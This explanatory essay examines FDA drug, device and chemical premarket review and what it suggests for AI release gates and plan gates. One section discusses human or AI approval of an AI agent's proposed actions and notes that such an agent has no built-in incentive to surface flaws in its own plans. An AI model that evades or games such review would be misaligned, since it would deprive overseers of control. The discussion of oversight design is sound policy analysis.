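# Premarket drug and device approval as a model for reviewing AI plans and releases

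## What premarket review is, and the claim that its value lies in forced testing

Premarket review is a legal rule that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has examined evidence about it and allowed the sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the rule to new drugs and to the riskier medical devices. The European Medicines Agency and dozens of national regulators run similar systems. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, pays for the studies, runs them and submits the results.

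Since about 2023, legislators, academics and some AI companies have proposed a comparable rule for advanced AI systems, often called "an FDA for AI". Whether the idea is good depends partly on what premarket review does for medicine, and scholars of drug law disagree about that. The usual view is that expert reviewers keep dangerous or useless products away from patients. Since the 2000s, a few law professors have argued that much of the benefit comes before the review, from trials that companies would not pay for if they could sell the drug without them.

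### How a new drug reaches the US market

According to Syed (2025), in *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, about one in a thousand candidate drug compounds gets through laboratory screening to human trials, and between one in ten and one in five of those wins approval. The firm first tests the compound on animals. Before giving it to a person, the firm must file an Investigational New Drug application, and the FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial.

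*Strategic Submissions* (Dubois, Gentry and Tunçel, 2026) describes the three phases that human trials usually follow. In Phase I, a small group of people takes the drug while researchers look for common side effects and work out how the body breaks it down. Phase II tests whether the drug works by comparing it with a placebo or another treatment in a larger group. Phase III enrols several hundred to several thousand patients. It costs much more than the earlier phases and yields better information on safety, effectiveness, dosage and interactions with other medicines. For uses that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012, the median number of these decisive trials was two.

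The firm then submits a new drug application, which contains the trial results, animal studies, manufacturing data and a proposed label. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, cites an Eli Lilly manager who told Congress in 2004 about an application of 417,000 pages for a single use. FDA reviewers may rerun the firm's analyses, ask for more data and read the records of individual trials before the agency decides. The agency approves a drug for a stated use (an "indication"), which the label describes, and the firm needs new evidence and a new approval to add another.

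### The laws behind it

Congress built this system in stages. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz, 2007) describes the market of the late nineteenth century, when most medicines failed to treat the illnesses they were supposed to cure, often made them worse, and carried whatever claims the seller thought customers wanted to read. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 outlawed adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but officials could act against a product only after it was on the market.

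The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 first gave the FDA a veto over new drugs. Congress passed it after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. The act required a firm to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but the drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object within sixty days.

The 1962 amendments followed the thalidomide disaster and FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to clear that drug for American use. They ended automatic approval when the FDA did not object, and they required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones. This requirement made large controlled trials a normal condition of approval.

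Premarket review of devices came later, with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sorted devices into three classes by risk and created two main routes to market. Full premarket approval, which the law reserves for the highest-risk class, resembles drug review. The maker must give reasonable assurance, usually with clinical data, that the particular device is safe and effective. Under the other route, called 510(k) after a section of the Act, the maker instead notifies the FDA before selling and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one, and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no new kind of safety question and performs as well. The older device may itself have reached the market through 510(k). The law article *Evidence and Extrapolation* treats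 510(k) clearance as one case of the general problem of when to extend an approval from a product or use with good evidence to a related one without it.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for what is distinctive about the drug system. The regulator makes a firm test its product before the firm takes some further step, such as selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Many rules have only one of these two parts. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, made developers of certain models report test results to the government, but no approval depended on them. An ordinary licensing requirement can block entry to a market without requiring any experiment.

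Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and veto strengthen each other. The agency can dictate how firms run their trials because it needs particular results to decide. Firms test more than they would choose to because the agency's bar for launching a product is probably higher than their own. They also have a reputation to protect, since drug companies earn more from their newest products than from their old ones, and a firm that misbehaves over one application puts the next at risk. On this account, most of the system's cost comes from the experiments that precede the agency's decision.

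### Protection, certification and information

The oldest justification for holding back a product that some people want to buy is protection. Patients cannot judge a drug for themselves, mistakes can kill them, and a competent agency can keep the worst products away. This fits the history of the statutes, most of which were driven by disasters. The objection is that illness harms people too, and a dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that the FDA would not. That argument has had political success. By June 2018, forty states and Congress had passed "right-to-try" laws meant to let such patients obtain unapproved drugs.

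Katz prefers to think of the agency as a certifier. If buyers cannot tell good medicines from bad, they will not pay extra for good ones, and honest firms will leave. Economists call this a "market for lemons", in which low quality drives out high. FDA approval lets buyers identify the drugs that work. That raises the value of a good drug, so Katz doubts that regulation and innovation are simply at odds. But a certifier does not obviously need the power to ban anything. The legal scholar Richard Epstein has argued that private bodies could certify drugs, and *From off-label prescribing towards a new FDA* proposes an agency modeled on the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which rates products and leaves the choice to the buyer.

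Both accounts assume that somebody already has the relevant facts. *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (Eisenberg 2007) started from the problem that nobody has them for a new drug, and proposed seeing the control of clinical trials as a way to motivate firms to supply information. Kapczynski developed this proposal into a fuller argument, which goes roughly as follows.

People can learn what a drug does only through long, expensive trials. The results are a public good, because one doctor can use them without leaving less for others, and it is hard to charge for them once they are released. Markets tend to undersupply public goods. Patents partly correct this, because a firm with the exclusive right to sell a drug will pay for a trial that might show the drug works in order to gain the extra sales.

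Patents reward firms for finding good news about a drug, but not bad news. If a trial shows that the drug causes heart attacks, the firm that paid for it loses money, and the benefit goes to patients, insurers and rival companies. A rival might therefore want to run the trial itself, but it would bear the whole cost while all the other rivals shared the gain. A patent wouldn't help, because nobody can charge people for deciding not to take a pill. Patents also give the owner of a drug a strong reason to avoid or hide bad news. Kapczynski calls the patent the carrot and the marketing ban the stick. Under the ban, the firm cannot sell the drug until it has run a trial that could go either way and has shown the agency the result.

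The painkiller Vioxx is the standard example. Merck sold it from 1999 to 2004. The company's own scientists had worried early on that it might harm the heart, but none of the studies Merck ran for FDA approval was designed to measure that risk. The proof came from a later trial of whether the drug could prevent colon polyps, a use for which Merck wanted a further approval. Eisenberg (2005), in *The Problem of New Uses*, gives figures for the gap between public and private value. One FDA scientist estimated that about 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths would have been avoided between 1999 and 2003 if doctors had prescribed other medicines. Merck lost $2.5 billion in annual sales and $26.8 billion in market value.

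The Merck case supports the claim that premarket review is valuable because it forces testing, but it also shows that forced testing answers only the questions the regulator thinks to ask. A demand for new evidence exposed the danger, but an earlier round of required trials had missed it because nobody made Merck run the tests that would have revealed it.

### The argument from unapproved uses

The best evidence for the information account is a rule that looks like a mistake under any other account. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for any other, a practice known as off-label prescribing, but the manufacturer may not promote those other uses until it has proved them to the FDA. For example, if the agency has approved a cholesterol drug for people who have had a heart attack, a doctor may prescribe it to a patient who has never had one, but the company's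 sales staff may not suggest doing so.

The law lets doctors prescribe drugs for off-label uses but restricts manufacturers from advertising those uses. Eisenberg, whom Kapczynski quotes, explained why this is puzzling. If off-label uses are dangerous, the law should forbid them, and if they are safe enough to allow, doctors should hear as much about them as possible. The rule makes sense if its purpose is to get trials done. A practising doctor cannot run a trial on thousands of patients, but the manufacturer has the expertise to do so, and often a patent that lets it earn the money back. The manufacturer wants to advertise, so the law withholds permission until it produces the evidence.

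Dubois and colleagues cite a US survey of the 160 most commonly prescribed drugs, which found that off-label prescriptions made up about 21 percent of use. Strong scientific evidence supported only 27 percent of the off-label uses. Some of the uses without strong evidence do harm. Tiagabine, which the FDA approved to reduce seizures in people with epilepsy, caused seizures in some patients who took it for other disorders.

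Kapczynski finds the same pattern elsewhere in the law. Between 2012 and 2015 the FDA allowed 99 percent of nearly 5,800 requests to use experimental drugs outside trials, but it did not let companies market those drugs to the same patients. That approval rate would be surprising if the agency's main aim were to shield sick people from risk. Dietary supplements can also be dangerous, yet the law requires far less testing of them. Supplement makers can seldom patent natural products, and Eisenberg's explanation for the lighter rules is that a testing requirement would probably drive supplements off the market without producing the tests.

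Someone who still favours the protection account can reply that companies have too much money at stake to describe their own products honestly, which is how governments usually defend the ban on off-label promotion. That would explain why the law leaves prescribing to doctors but restricts what companies can say. Even if the rule fits the information account, it may have come about for other reasons, such as an old reluctance in Congress to tell doctors how to practise. A case where the promotion rule changed would help test the information account, which predicts that fewer firms will bother to get new uses approved if they can advertise them without approval.

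In December 2012, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Caronia* that the constitutional right to free speech protects truthful off-label promotion, even by drug companies. The ruling bound only one region, but the FDA did not appeal, and firms across the country could reasonably conclude that the risk of prosecution had fallen. Dubois and colleagues used records of companies' research projects to study approvals after the ruling. For each drug and disease, they measured time from the start of Phase III and estimated the "hazard" of approval, the chance that a use still waiting for approval gets it in the next period. They compared later uses of a drug with first uses, because a company must win at least one approval to sell a drug at all, whatever the rules on promotion.

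After the ruling, the hazard of approval for additional uses fell by 41 to 51 percent relative to first uses, in models that adjusted for patent life, competition and the seriousness of the disease. The two groups had shown no sign of diverging before the ruling. In models with fewer adjustments, the drop was 19 to 31 percent, and only two of the five estimates were statistically distinguishable from no change. Without any adjustment, drugs averaged 0.49 additional approvals each in 2000–2012 and 0.47 in 2013–2018. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the statistical adjustments, but all of these figures show a decline, as the information account predicts.

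The study also measured approvals rather than trials, and every use in the sample had already reached Phase III. Some firms may have abandoned their trials, which would have left evidence uncollected. Others may have finished them and kept the results for their sales staff, in which case the evidence exists but the FDA didn't check it. The data cannot distinguish these cases. A companion analysis of France, where a new rule was supposed to restrict off-label use, found no significant change in what companies submitted. Other research suggests that French doctors kept prescribing as before, so the rule probably didn't affect sales.

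### Where the account runs out

Some economists draw the opposite lesson from off-label prescribing. Klein and Tabarrok (2008), in *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue against FDA Efficacy Requirements?*, ask whether the law could also drop the proof of effectiveness for new drugs, since doctors already manage without it for new uses of old ones. Some evidence supports the idea. Dubois and colleagues report French research in which patients who took off-label drugs for depression did no worse than those on approved ones, and in which a ban on off-label prescribing would have raised spending on prescription drugs by 15 percent without improving health. But an off-label drug has already been through all three phases of trials for another use, so doctors who experiment with it know roughly how toxic it is and at what dose. They would lose that knowledge too if the trials for the first use were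 dropped.

A more serious limit is that withholding approval only pushes a firm to run trials if it expects to profit from them. The drug industry spends tens of billions of dollars a year on trials of new drugs but, as Roin (2016) points out in *Solving the Problem of New Uses*, almost nothing on trials of new uses for drugs whose patents have expired. The marketing rule is the same in both cases, but once a patent has expired, any generic manufacturer could take the sales that a successful trial created. Firms therefore have little reason to pay for one, and the new uses go largely untested.

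Making payment for a drug depend on evidence that it works also gives a firm a reason to produce that evidence, without a ban on sales. *Gatekeeping Drugs* (Simon, 2025) looks to the bodies that pay for medicines, some of which already reimburse certain off-label uses based on evidence of effectiveness.

Trial information is less available to the public than the public-good theory suggests. The FDA holds a vast store of trial data but, according to *The Big Data Regulator Rebooted*, releases very little of it to researchers, doctors and patients. Eisenberg had already noticed that if the system is meant to supply information, the secrecy of trial data and the heavy emphasis on studies done before approval rather than after it both seem hard to defend.

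Syed reaches a compatible view from the economics of the industry, arguing that a new medicine consists of the knowledge that a compound exists and the knowledge that it is safe and effective in people. The search for compounds is cheap at each step but mostly fails. Clinical trials fail less often but cost far more, making up around 70 percent of total development costs in the studies the industry prefers. A 2021 review of 22 studies of drug development costs found that 13 left out the research done before trials. If Syed's analysis is right, a drug company mainly produces trial data and charges for it by selling the pill.

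Syed wants to replace drug patents with a period of exclusive sales, granted as a reward for trial data. That would pay for trials more directly, but firms would still be rewarded for favourable results because the reward comes through sales, a point Kapczynski makes about existing exclusivity rules. With either patents or exclusivity, something else has to make the firm run a trial that might ruin the product's sales.

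### Producing, validating and judging

An approval process can serve three separate functions. It can lead applicants to produce new evidence. Reviewers can validate the evidence submitted, checking that it is complete, correctly analysed and honestly reported. They can also judge whether the evidence, taken at face value, is good enough to approve the product.

Kapczynski stresses the difference between producing evidence and validating it, and a study of antidepressants shows why it matters. Of 74 registered trials, the FDA's reviewers counted 38 (51 percent) as positive. Readers of the medical journals saw 51 trials, of which 48 (94 percent) appeared positive. The evidence had all been produced, but only someone with access to all of it and the time to go through it could tell how good the drugs were.

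Judging is different again, because two people can accept the same data and disagree about what to do. The same strong opioid may be worth its risks for someone in severe pain but not for someone with a mild chronic ache. Judging can also move from the FDA to another institution, such as a court. In a 2015 case that followed *Caronia*, a federal court allowed Amarin to promote its fish-oil drug for reducing the risk of coronary disease, although the FDA objected that the evidence was inadequate. The judge had almost none of the data that drug reviewers see.

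Producing evidence and validating it require different things. To get evidence produced, a regulator needs a credible threat of refusal and a clear statement of what the applicant must test. In principle, the official who reads the results need not be brilliant. This makes the information account attractive to anyone designing an approval process in a field with few competent reviewers. But Kapczynski thinks that production and validation depend on each other, since a firm that nobody checks can easily slant its data. Someone also has to know enough to decide which tests to require. With Vioxx, that expertise was missing when the trials were planned, and even a skilled reviewer could not have supplied a measurement that Merck never took.

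### Gates for AI

For AI, a release gate is an approval that a developer must get before deploying a model or making it available. A plan gate is an approval that an AI system must get before it carries out a plan or action. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might propose moving the customer database and have to wait until a person or another AI system agrees.

Policymakers in Washington are now considering release gates for AI models. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that the administration was studying an order under which models that might create security vulnerabilities could be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that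 OpenAI asked in September for national rules that include testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment. A draft Senate bill from the same month would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

These proposals all include a veto, but not necessarily an evidence demand, which tells the applicant what to test and show. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is generally hostile to such schemes, complained in July about how the government was applying the White House's order on frontier AI. It said the government had evaluated models, held them back and then allowed their release, while nobody outside knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. If this account is accurate, the process gave developers little reason to run one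 test over another, because they did not know what they had to show. Reviewers can still judge models under such a process, but it will do little to produce new evidence.

The marketing ban pushes a drug company to test its product because the company loses sales until it has the evidence. An AI system that submits a plan for approval has no sales to lose, so any incentive to look for problems with the plan must come from how people trained it or set it up. The plan may also call for an action that nobody can test in advance.

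For both gates, the question is which of the three jobs would make the gate worth having. If it is producing evidence, most of the effort should go into the list of required tests, and a reviewer who knows less than the applicant may still be useful. If it is validation, the reviewer needs access to the applicant's raw records and the staff to work through them. If it is judgement, the gate needs a reviewer who can recognise a bad model or plan when the applicant has not, and such reviewers are the scarcest of these resources.

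## What evidence demands have achieved for drugs, devices and chemicals, and what they have cost

If much of the value of premarket review comes from forcing companies to test their products, people should know less about products whose makers never had to test them. Regulators have created several chances to check this, mostly by accident, by changing what applicants had to show or treating similar products differently. In each case, it also matters whether a well-informed reviewer could have predicted the result without the test. If so, a government could hire better reviewers instead of requiring a trial that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

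### Drugs that went on sale without proof that they worked

The 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness also covered drugs already on the market, so the FDA had to reassess the medicines it had allowed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, and the Academy recruited about 180 specialists and divided them into 30 panels, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013).

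The panels relied on existing evidence and did not order new trials. The National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966* reprints the FDA's instructions, which gave each firm 60 days to submit its labels, five to ten key references and any unpublished data relevant to its claims. The panels therefore saw roughly the evidence about effectiveness that companies had chosen to gather when approval did not depend on effectiveness.

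Most of the drugs were effective for at least one use, but most of the claims made for them lacked substantial evidence. The Supreme Court summarised the panels' results in a 1973 case, *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, which FindLaw publishes. The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and found no substantial evidence of effectiveness for 70 percent of the claims. They judged only 434 drugs, about one in nine, effective for every use the maker claimed. In a letter to Congress quoted in Karst (2016), *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, the FDA put the number of products at about 3,400 and said that by 1984 it had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use.

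The panels often had no way to tell whether a poorly supported claim was true. Freis (1970), who chaired one of the two panels that reviewed about 300 heart and blood-pressure products, reported in *Cardiovascular Drugs* that for several categories of drug the panels could not find a single well-designed controlled trial. The supporting evidence often consisted of a few testimonials. Long-acting nitrite tablets for angina were hard to judge because chest pain varies with the day and the season. In one trial that Freis cites, half the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting tablets did better than the placebo. A doctor who gave such a tablet would have seen many patients improve and would naturally have credited the drug.

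Without a conclusive trial, Freis's panel relied on published reports and on its members' own clinical experience, which was open to the same error. The members were among the best-informed reviewers in the country and could see that the evidence was bad, but they could not tell from it whether the tablets worked.

FDA staff had already been in this position with Lutrexin, which the firm Hynson recommended for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The agency told Hynson that its studies were too poorly controlled to support these claims and urged it not to promote the drug for threatened miscarriage. But the 1938 law let the FDA consider only safety, so Lutrexin went on sale. When the panels later asked for proof, Hynson sent a list of articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It then submitted more data, which a majority of the Supreme Court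 thought good enough to earn a hearing, though this did not establish that the drug worked. Hynson had been able to sell Lutrexin for years without better evidence, even though the FDA had identified the problem at the start.

The old law may have been responsible for less than the review suggests. The modern randomised trial dates only from the 1940s, so the panels judged some of the older drugs by a standard that hardly existed when those drugs were launched. The timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Freis's panels found good or excellent evidence for digitalis drugs, many blood-pressure drugs and diuretics, and other firms could have tested their products in the same way.

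Asking for evidence after a product is on sale also proved very slow. The FDA rated Cyclospasmol, a drug for poor circulation, "possibly effective" in 1971, and a notice in the Federal Register (1996) shows the agency still dealing with it. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision in May 2026 on a group of hormone tablets, in a case with a docket number from 1976, and a few other cases are still open. Until its case closes, a drug may stay on the market and keep earning money for its company. Karst reports that in February 2016 the national drug directory had slightly fewer than 250 entries for drugs with open cases, and only about 50 of those were for approved products.

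### Promising drugs that failed in larger trials

Final trials can expose problems in products that had seemed good enough to approve. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices that did well in phase 2 and then disappointed in phase 3. The larger trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven.

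Torcetrapib is the best-known example of a drug that improved a lab measurement but harmed patients. Pfizer designed it to prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol and lowering "bad" cholesterol, and in phase 2 it did both. In a phase 3 trial of more than 15,000 patients, cholesterol levels again improved, but patients on the drug were 25 percent more likely to have a major cardiac event than those on placebo and 58 percent more likely to die. Semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, lowered the blood level of its target protein, but patients who took it ended up thinking and functioning worse than those on placebo.

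Some phase 2 trials misled even though they measured the outcome that matters rather than a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for it. In a trial of 44 people with the nerve disease ALS, all the patients given lithium were alive after 15 months, while 30 percent of the others had died. In a later trial of more than 200, 50 percent of the lithium group and 59 percent of the placebo group survived. In a trial of 123 women with an aggressive breast cancer, adding iniparib to chemotherapy lengthened survival. In a trial of 519 patients, median survival was 11.8 months with the drug and 11.1 months without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

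Part of the reason is that small trials give noisy results, and companies take forward the drugs whose results look best. Some of those drugs did well by luck, which doesn't carry over to the next trial.

In most of these cases, a good reviewer could have found a reason for doubt, and in some a strong one, but only the trial could settle the matter. Imiquimod cream, already approved for genital warts, cleared the bumps of a common childhood skin infection in over 90 percent of the children who used it in phase 2. But those bumps usually go away by themselves within a year, and the trial compared the cream with freezing and had no placebo group, so a sceptical reader would have discounted the result heavily. In phase 3 the cream cleared 24 percent of cases, and the placebo cleared 26 to 28 percent. The early evidence against torcetrapib was weaker. Some phase 2 patients had slight rises in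 blood pressure, which might have worried a reviewer, but nobody could have calculated from them that the drug would increase deaths by 58 percent. Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million on it.

The FDA had an interest in publishing these cases. BioPharma Dive noted that the report came out while several critics of the agency's standards were rumoured candidates to lead it. The FDA picked the 22 cases from a larger pool to cover a range of products and diseases, and it says they do not give a success rate. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results* comes closer to a success rate. It found that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage development fail during or after their decisive trials, mainly because of problems with safety or effectiveness.

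The FDA's formal refusals come on top of that. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs. The agency approved half of them on first submission and 73.5 percent eventually. The two studies cover different sets of drugs, so one cannot simply multiply their figures, but they suggest that much of the sorting happens when companies read their own trial results, before a reviewer turns anything down. They don't show how many of those trials companies would have run without the rule. Some would have been worth running to persuade doctors and insurers, but the record from before 1962 suggests that many would not have been.

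### Heart trials for diabetes drugs

In 2008 the FDA changed the evidence it demanded for type 2 diabetes drugs without changing its power to refuse them. Until then, companies had won approval by showing that their drugs lowered blood sugar, usually in trials of about six months. In 2007, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (Nissen and Wolski) pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a best-selling diabetes drug, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent. The estimate was shaky because the trials had not been designed to count heart attacks and had recorded few of them.

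In December 2008 the FDA told companies to rule out a large increase in cardiovascular risk before approval. They were to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in patients on the new drug with the rate in a control group, and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio. The top of that interval had to be below 1.8, which meant the data were hard to reconcile with an 80 percent increase in risk. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but had to keep testing until it could rule out a 30 percent increase.

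Those two numbers determined the size of the trials. If a drug has no effect on the heart, and the company wants a 90 percent chance of showing that the risk ratio is below some limit R, a trial with two equal groups needs about 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)² events. That is roughly 120 heart attacks, strokes and deaths for a limit of 1.8, and roughly 610 for a limit of 1.3. If 4 percent of patients have such an event each year, 610 events take about 15,000 patient-years to collect. Six-month trials in fairly healthy people could not produce enough events, so companies recruited thousands of patients with heart disease and followed them for years.

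Boehringer Ingelheim and Eli Lilly ran one of these trials, EMPA-REG OUTCOME, for their drug empagliflozin. *Empagliflozin, Cardiovascular Outcomes, and Mortality in Type 2 Diabetes* (Zinman et al., 2015) reports the results. Investigators assigned 7,020 patients with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease to the drug or a placebo and followed them for a median of 3.1 years. In that time, 10.5 percent of patients on empagliflozin had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 12.1 percent of those on placebo. The drug passed the safety test and also appeared to protect patients. Cardiovascular deaths were 3.7 percent on empagliflozin and 5.9 percent on placebo, deaths from any cause were 5.7 and 8.3 percent, and hospital admissions for heart failure were about a third lower on the drug.

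The FDA had asked only whether empagliflozin did harm. The companies had planned to test for a benefit if the safety result came out well, but few specialists expected one this large from a drug that lowers blood sugar modestly. Researchers still argue about the mechanism. Even an expert reviewer could hardly have predicted from the blood-sugar data behind the drug's 2014 approval that it would cut cardiovascular deaths by more than a third. Later trials confirmed that empagliflozin and related drugs help people with heart failure, including those without diabetes, and doctors now prescribe them for it.

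The same demand also led to the discovery of an unexpected harm. In a trial of 16,492 patients, saxagliptin made no difference to the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but 3.5 percent of those taking it were hospitalized for heart failure, against 2.8 percent on placebo. The FDA's chosen measure did not include heart failure. The researchers saw the difference because they were closely following a very large number of sick people for another reason.

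By 2020 companies had completed more than a dozen of these trials, and none had found the increase in heart attacks and strokes that had prompted the rule. In March that year the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a broader and cheaper requirement. Instead of ruling out a particular risk ratio, companies would need at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in phase 3, with at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease. The change was sensible, since the expensive trials had repeatedly produced the same reassuring result. But if the 2020 requirement had been in force ten years earlier, companies might never have run EMPA-REG OUTCOME, or might have run it much later.

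### Chemicals with and without a testing rule

American law long provided for review of new industrial chemicals while demanding almost no evidence from companies. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. It had to submit any test data it already had but didn't have to generate more. If the EPA didn't act in time, the company could go ahead.

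Companies responded as the information account would predict. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that most notices included no test data and only about 15 percent included health or safety data. A firm that tested its chemical risked finding something it would have to disclose. The EPA could order tests only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people would be exposed to a lot of it, which was difficult without data. The agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in use when the law took effect.

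EPA scientists filled the gap with models that predict how a chemical will behave from its structure and from what they know about similar molecules. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a well-informed reviewer working without the test. American and European officials once checked the predictions against European laboratory results. The models were good at identifying chemicals that would not break down readily in the environment, but worse at predicting some basic physical properties, such as boiling point and vapour pressure. The quality of the predictions depended heavily on what was being predicted, even though chemists can compare a new compound with thousands of measured ones, which is more than most reviewers of new products have.

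From 1981, Europe required a basic set of tests for new chemicals but exempted about 100,000 already on the market. In a 2001 white paper, the European Commission counted only about 2,700 new chemicals since 1981 and complained that the arrangement discouraged innovation. A company had to start testing a new chemical once it sold as little as 10 kilograms a year but could sell an old one by the tonne with no tests, so the rule protected untested chemicals from competition.

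The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, applied one rule, "no data, no market", to both new and existing chemicals. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and larger tonnages require more data. By the last major deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. Regulators now hold far more information about the chemicals Europeans use, though companies met many requirements with results from similar substances instead of new tests. Companies could mostly register a chemical without a regulator reading the file first. When German authorities examined files on high-volume chemicals, they found that about a third failed at least one requirement.

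In 2016 Congress strengthened the American system by requiring the EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical before a company may manufacture it, and by letting the agency order tests without first showing that there may be a risk. Congress still did not require companies to submit a standard set of tests with each notice, so reviewers had more decisions to make but no guarantee of more test data. The GAO found in 2023 that the EPA had been finishing its reviews within 90 days less than a tenth of the time. Staff shortages and old computer systems were partly to blame. Nobody has yet shown that either system leaves people healthier than the other, and showing it would be very hard because chemical exposures are small, mixed and slow to cause disease.

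### Devices that reached the market by resemblance

Medical devices allow a comparison within one agency, because the FDA has two main routes to market. Full approval usually requires clinical data, while 510(k) clearance is based on similarity to an older device. If the demand for evidence matters, devices cleared through 510(k) should cause more problems than similar devices with full approval.

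Two studies of device recalls seem to contradict each other because far more devices go through 510(k) than through full approval. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA thought the fault could cause serious injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 71 percent had come through 510(k) and 19 percent through full approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* (Dubin and colleagues, 2021) followed individual devices and found that manufacturers had recalled about 11 percent of those cleared through 510(k) and 27 percent of those with full approval.

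Full approval is for devices like pacemakers and heart valves, which are complicated, can kill when they fail, and attract close attention after they go on sale. Recall rates mostly reflect those differences, so they are not evidence that clinical trials make devices worse. A better comparison would put the same product through both routes.

Two versions of one artificial hip went through different FDA reviews. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold both versions of the metal-on-metal implant, called the ASR, with the same metal cup. The FDA cleared the total hip replacement through 510(k) in 2005 without a clinical trial. The other version, which caps the patient's thigh bone instead of replacing the top of it, needed full approval in the United States. DePuy ran a trial, and in 2009 the FDA declined to approve the device on the data it had. By then surgeons had been implanting the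 total hip replacement in Americans for four years. DePuy recalled both versions worldwide in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. An engineer might have worried about metal wearing against metal, but it took patient records to show how often the hips failed. This is only one product, but it is a better comparison than thousands of recalls of unrelated devices.

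The vast majority of devices that use AI reach the market through 510(k), many with little clinical evidence. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 130 of them. For 126, the summaries described only retrospective studies, in which developers run the software on old data. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which would follow patients as doctors used the software. To show why this could matter, the team trained models to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on X-rays from others. The models did worse on the other hospitals' X-rays, which a reviewer could not have learned by reading the code.

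The gap has narrowed only slightly since then. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43 percent). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them in 182 recall events, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

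Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, as one would expect if better tests had caught some of the faults. But publicly traded companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90 percent of the recall events. Large companies sell more units and may report problems sooner, so some of the pattern probably reflects who sold each device and how many hospitals used it. Some devices may also have avoided recall because nobody checked them for faults.

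### Fewer drugs, later drugs and shorter trials

The classic estimate of the drawbacks of testing requirements comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) calls the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Peltzman counted about 41 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year in the eight years after. A model that predicted new introductions from the earlier growth of the drug market suggested that the number should have stayed about the same, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law.

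A fall from 41 new drugs to 16 would be welcome if the missing 25 were useless. Peltzman tried to test this using sales data. If doctors before 1962 had often tried new drugs and dropped them as ineffective, sales of new drugs should have held up better once the 1962 amendments kept ineffective ones off the market. Peltzman saw little sign of this, and concluded that the amendments had blocked good drugs as well as bad ones and cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

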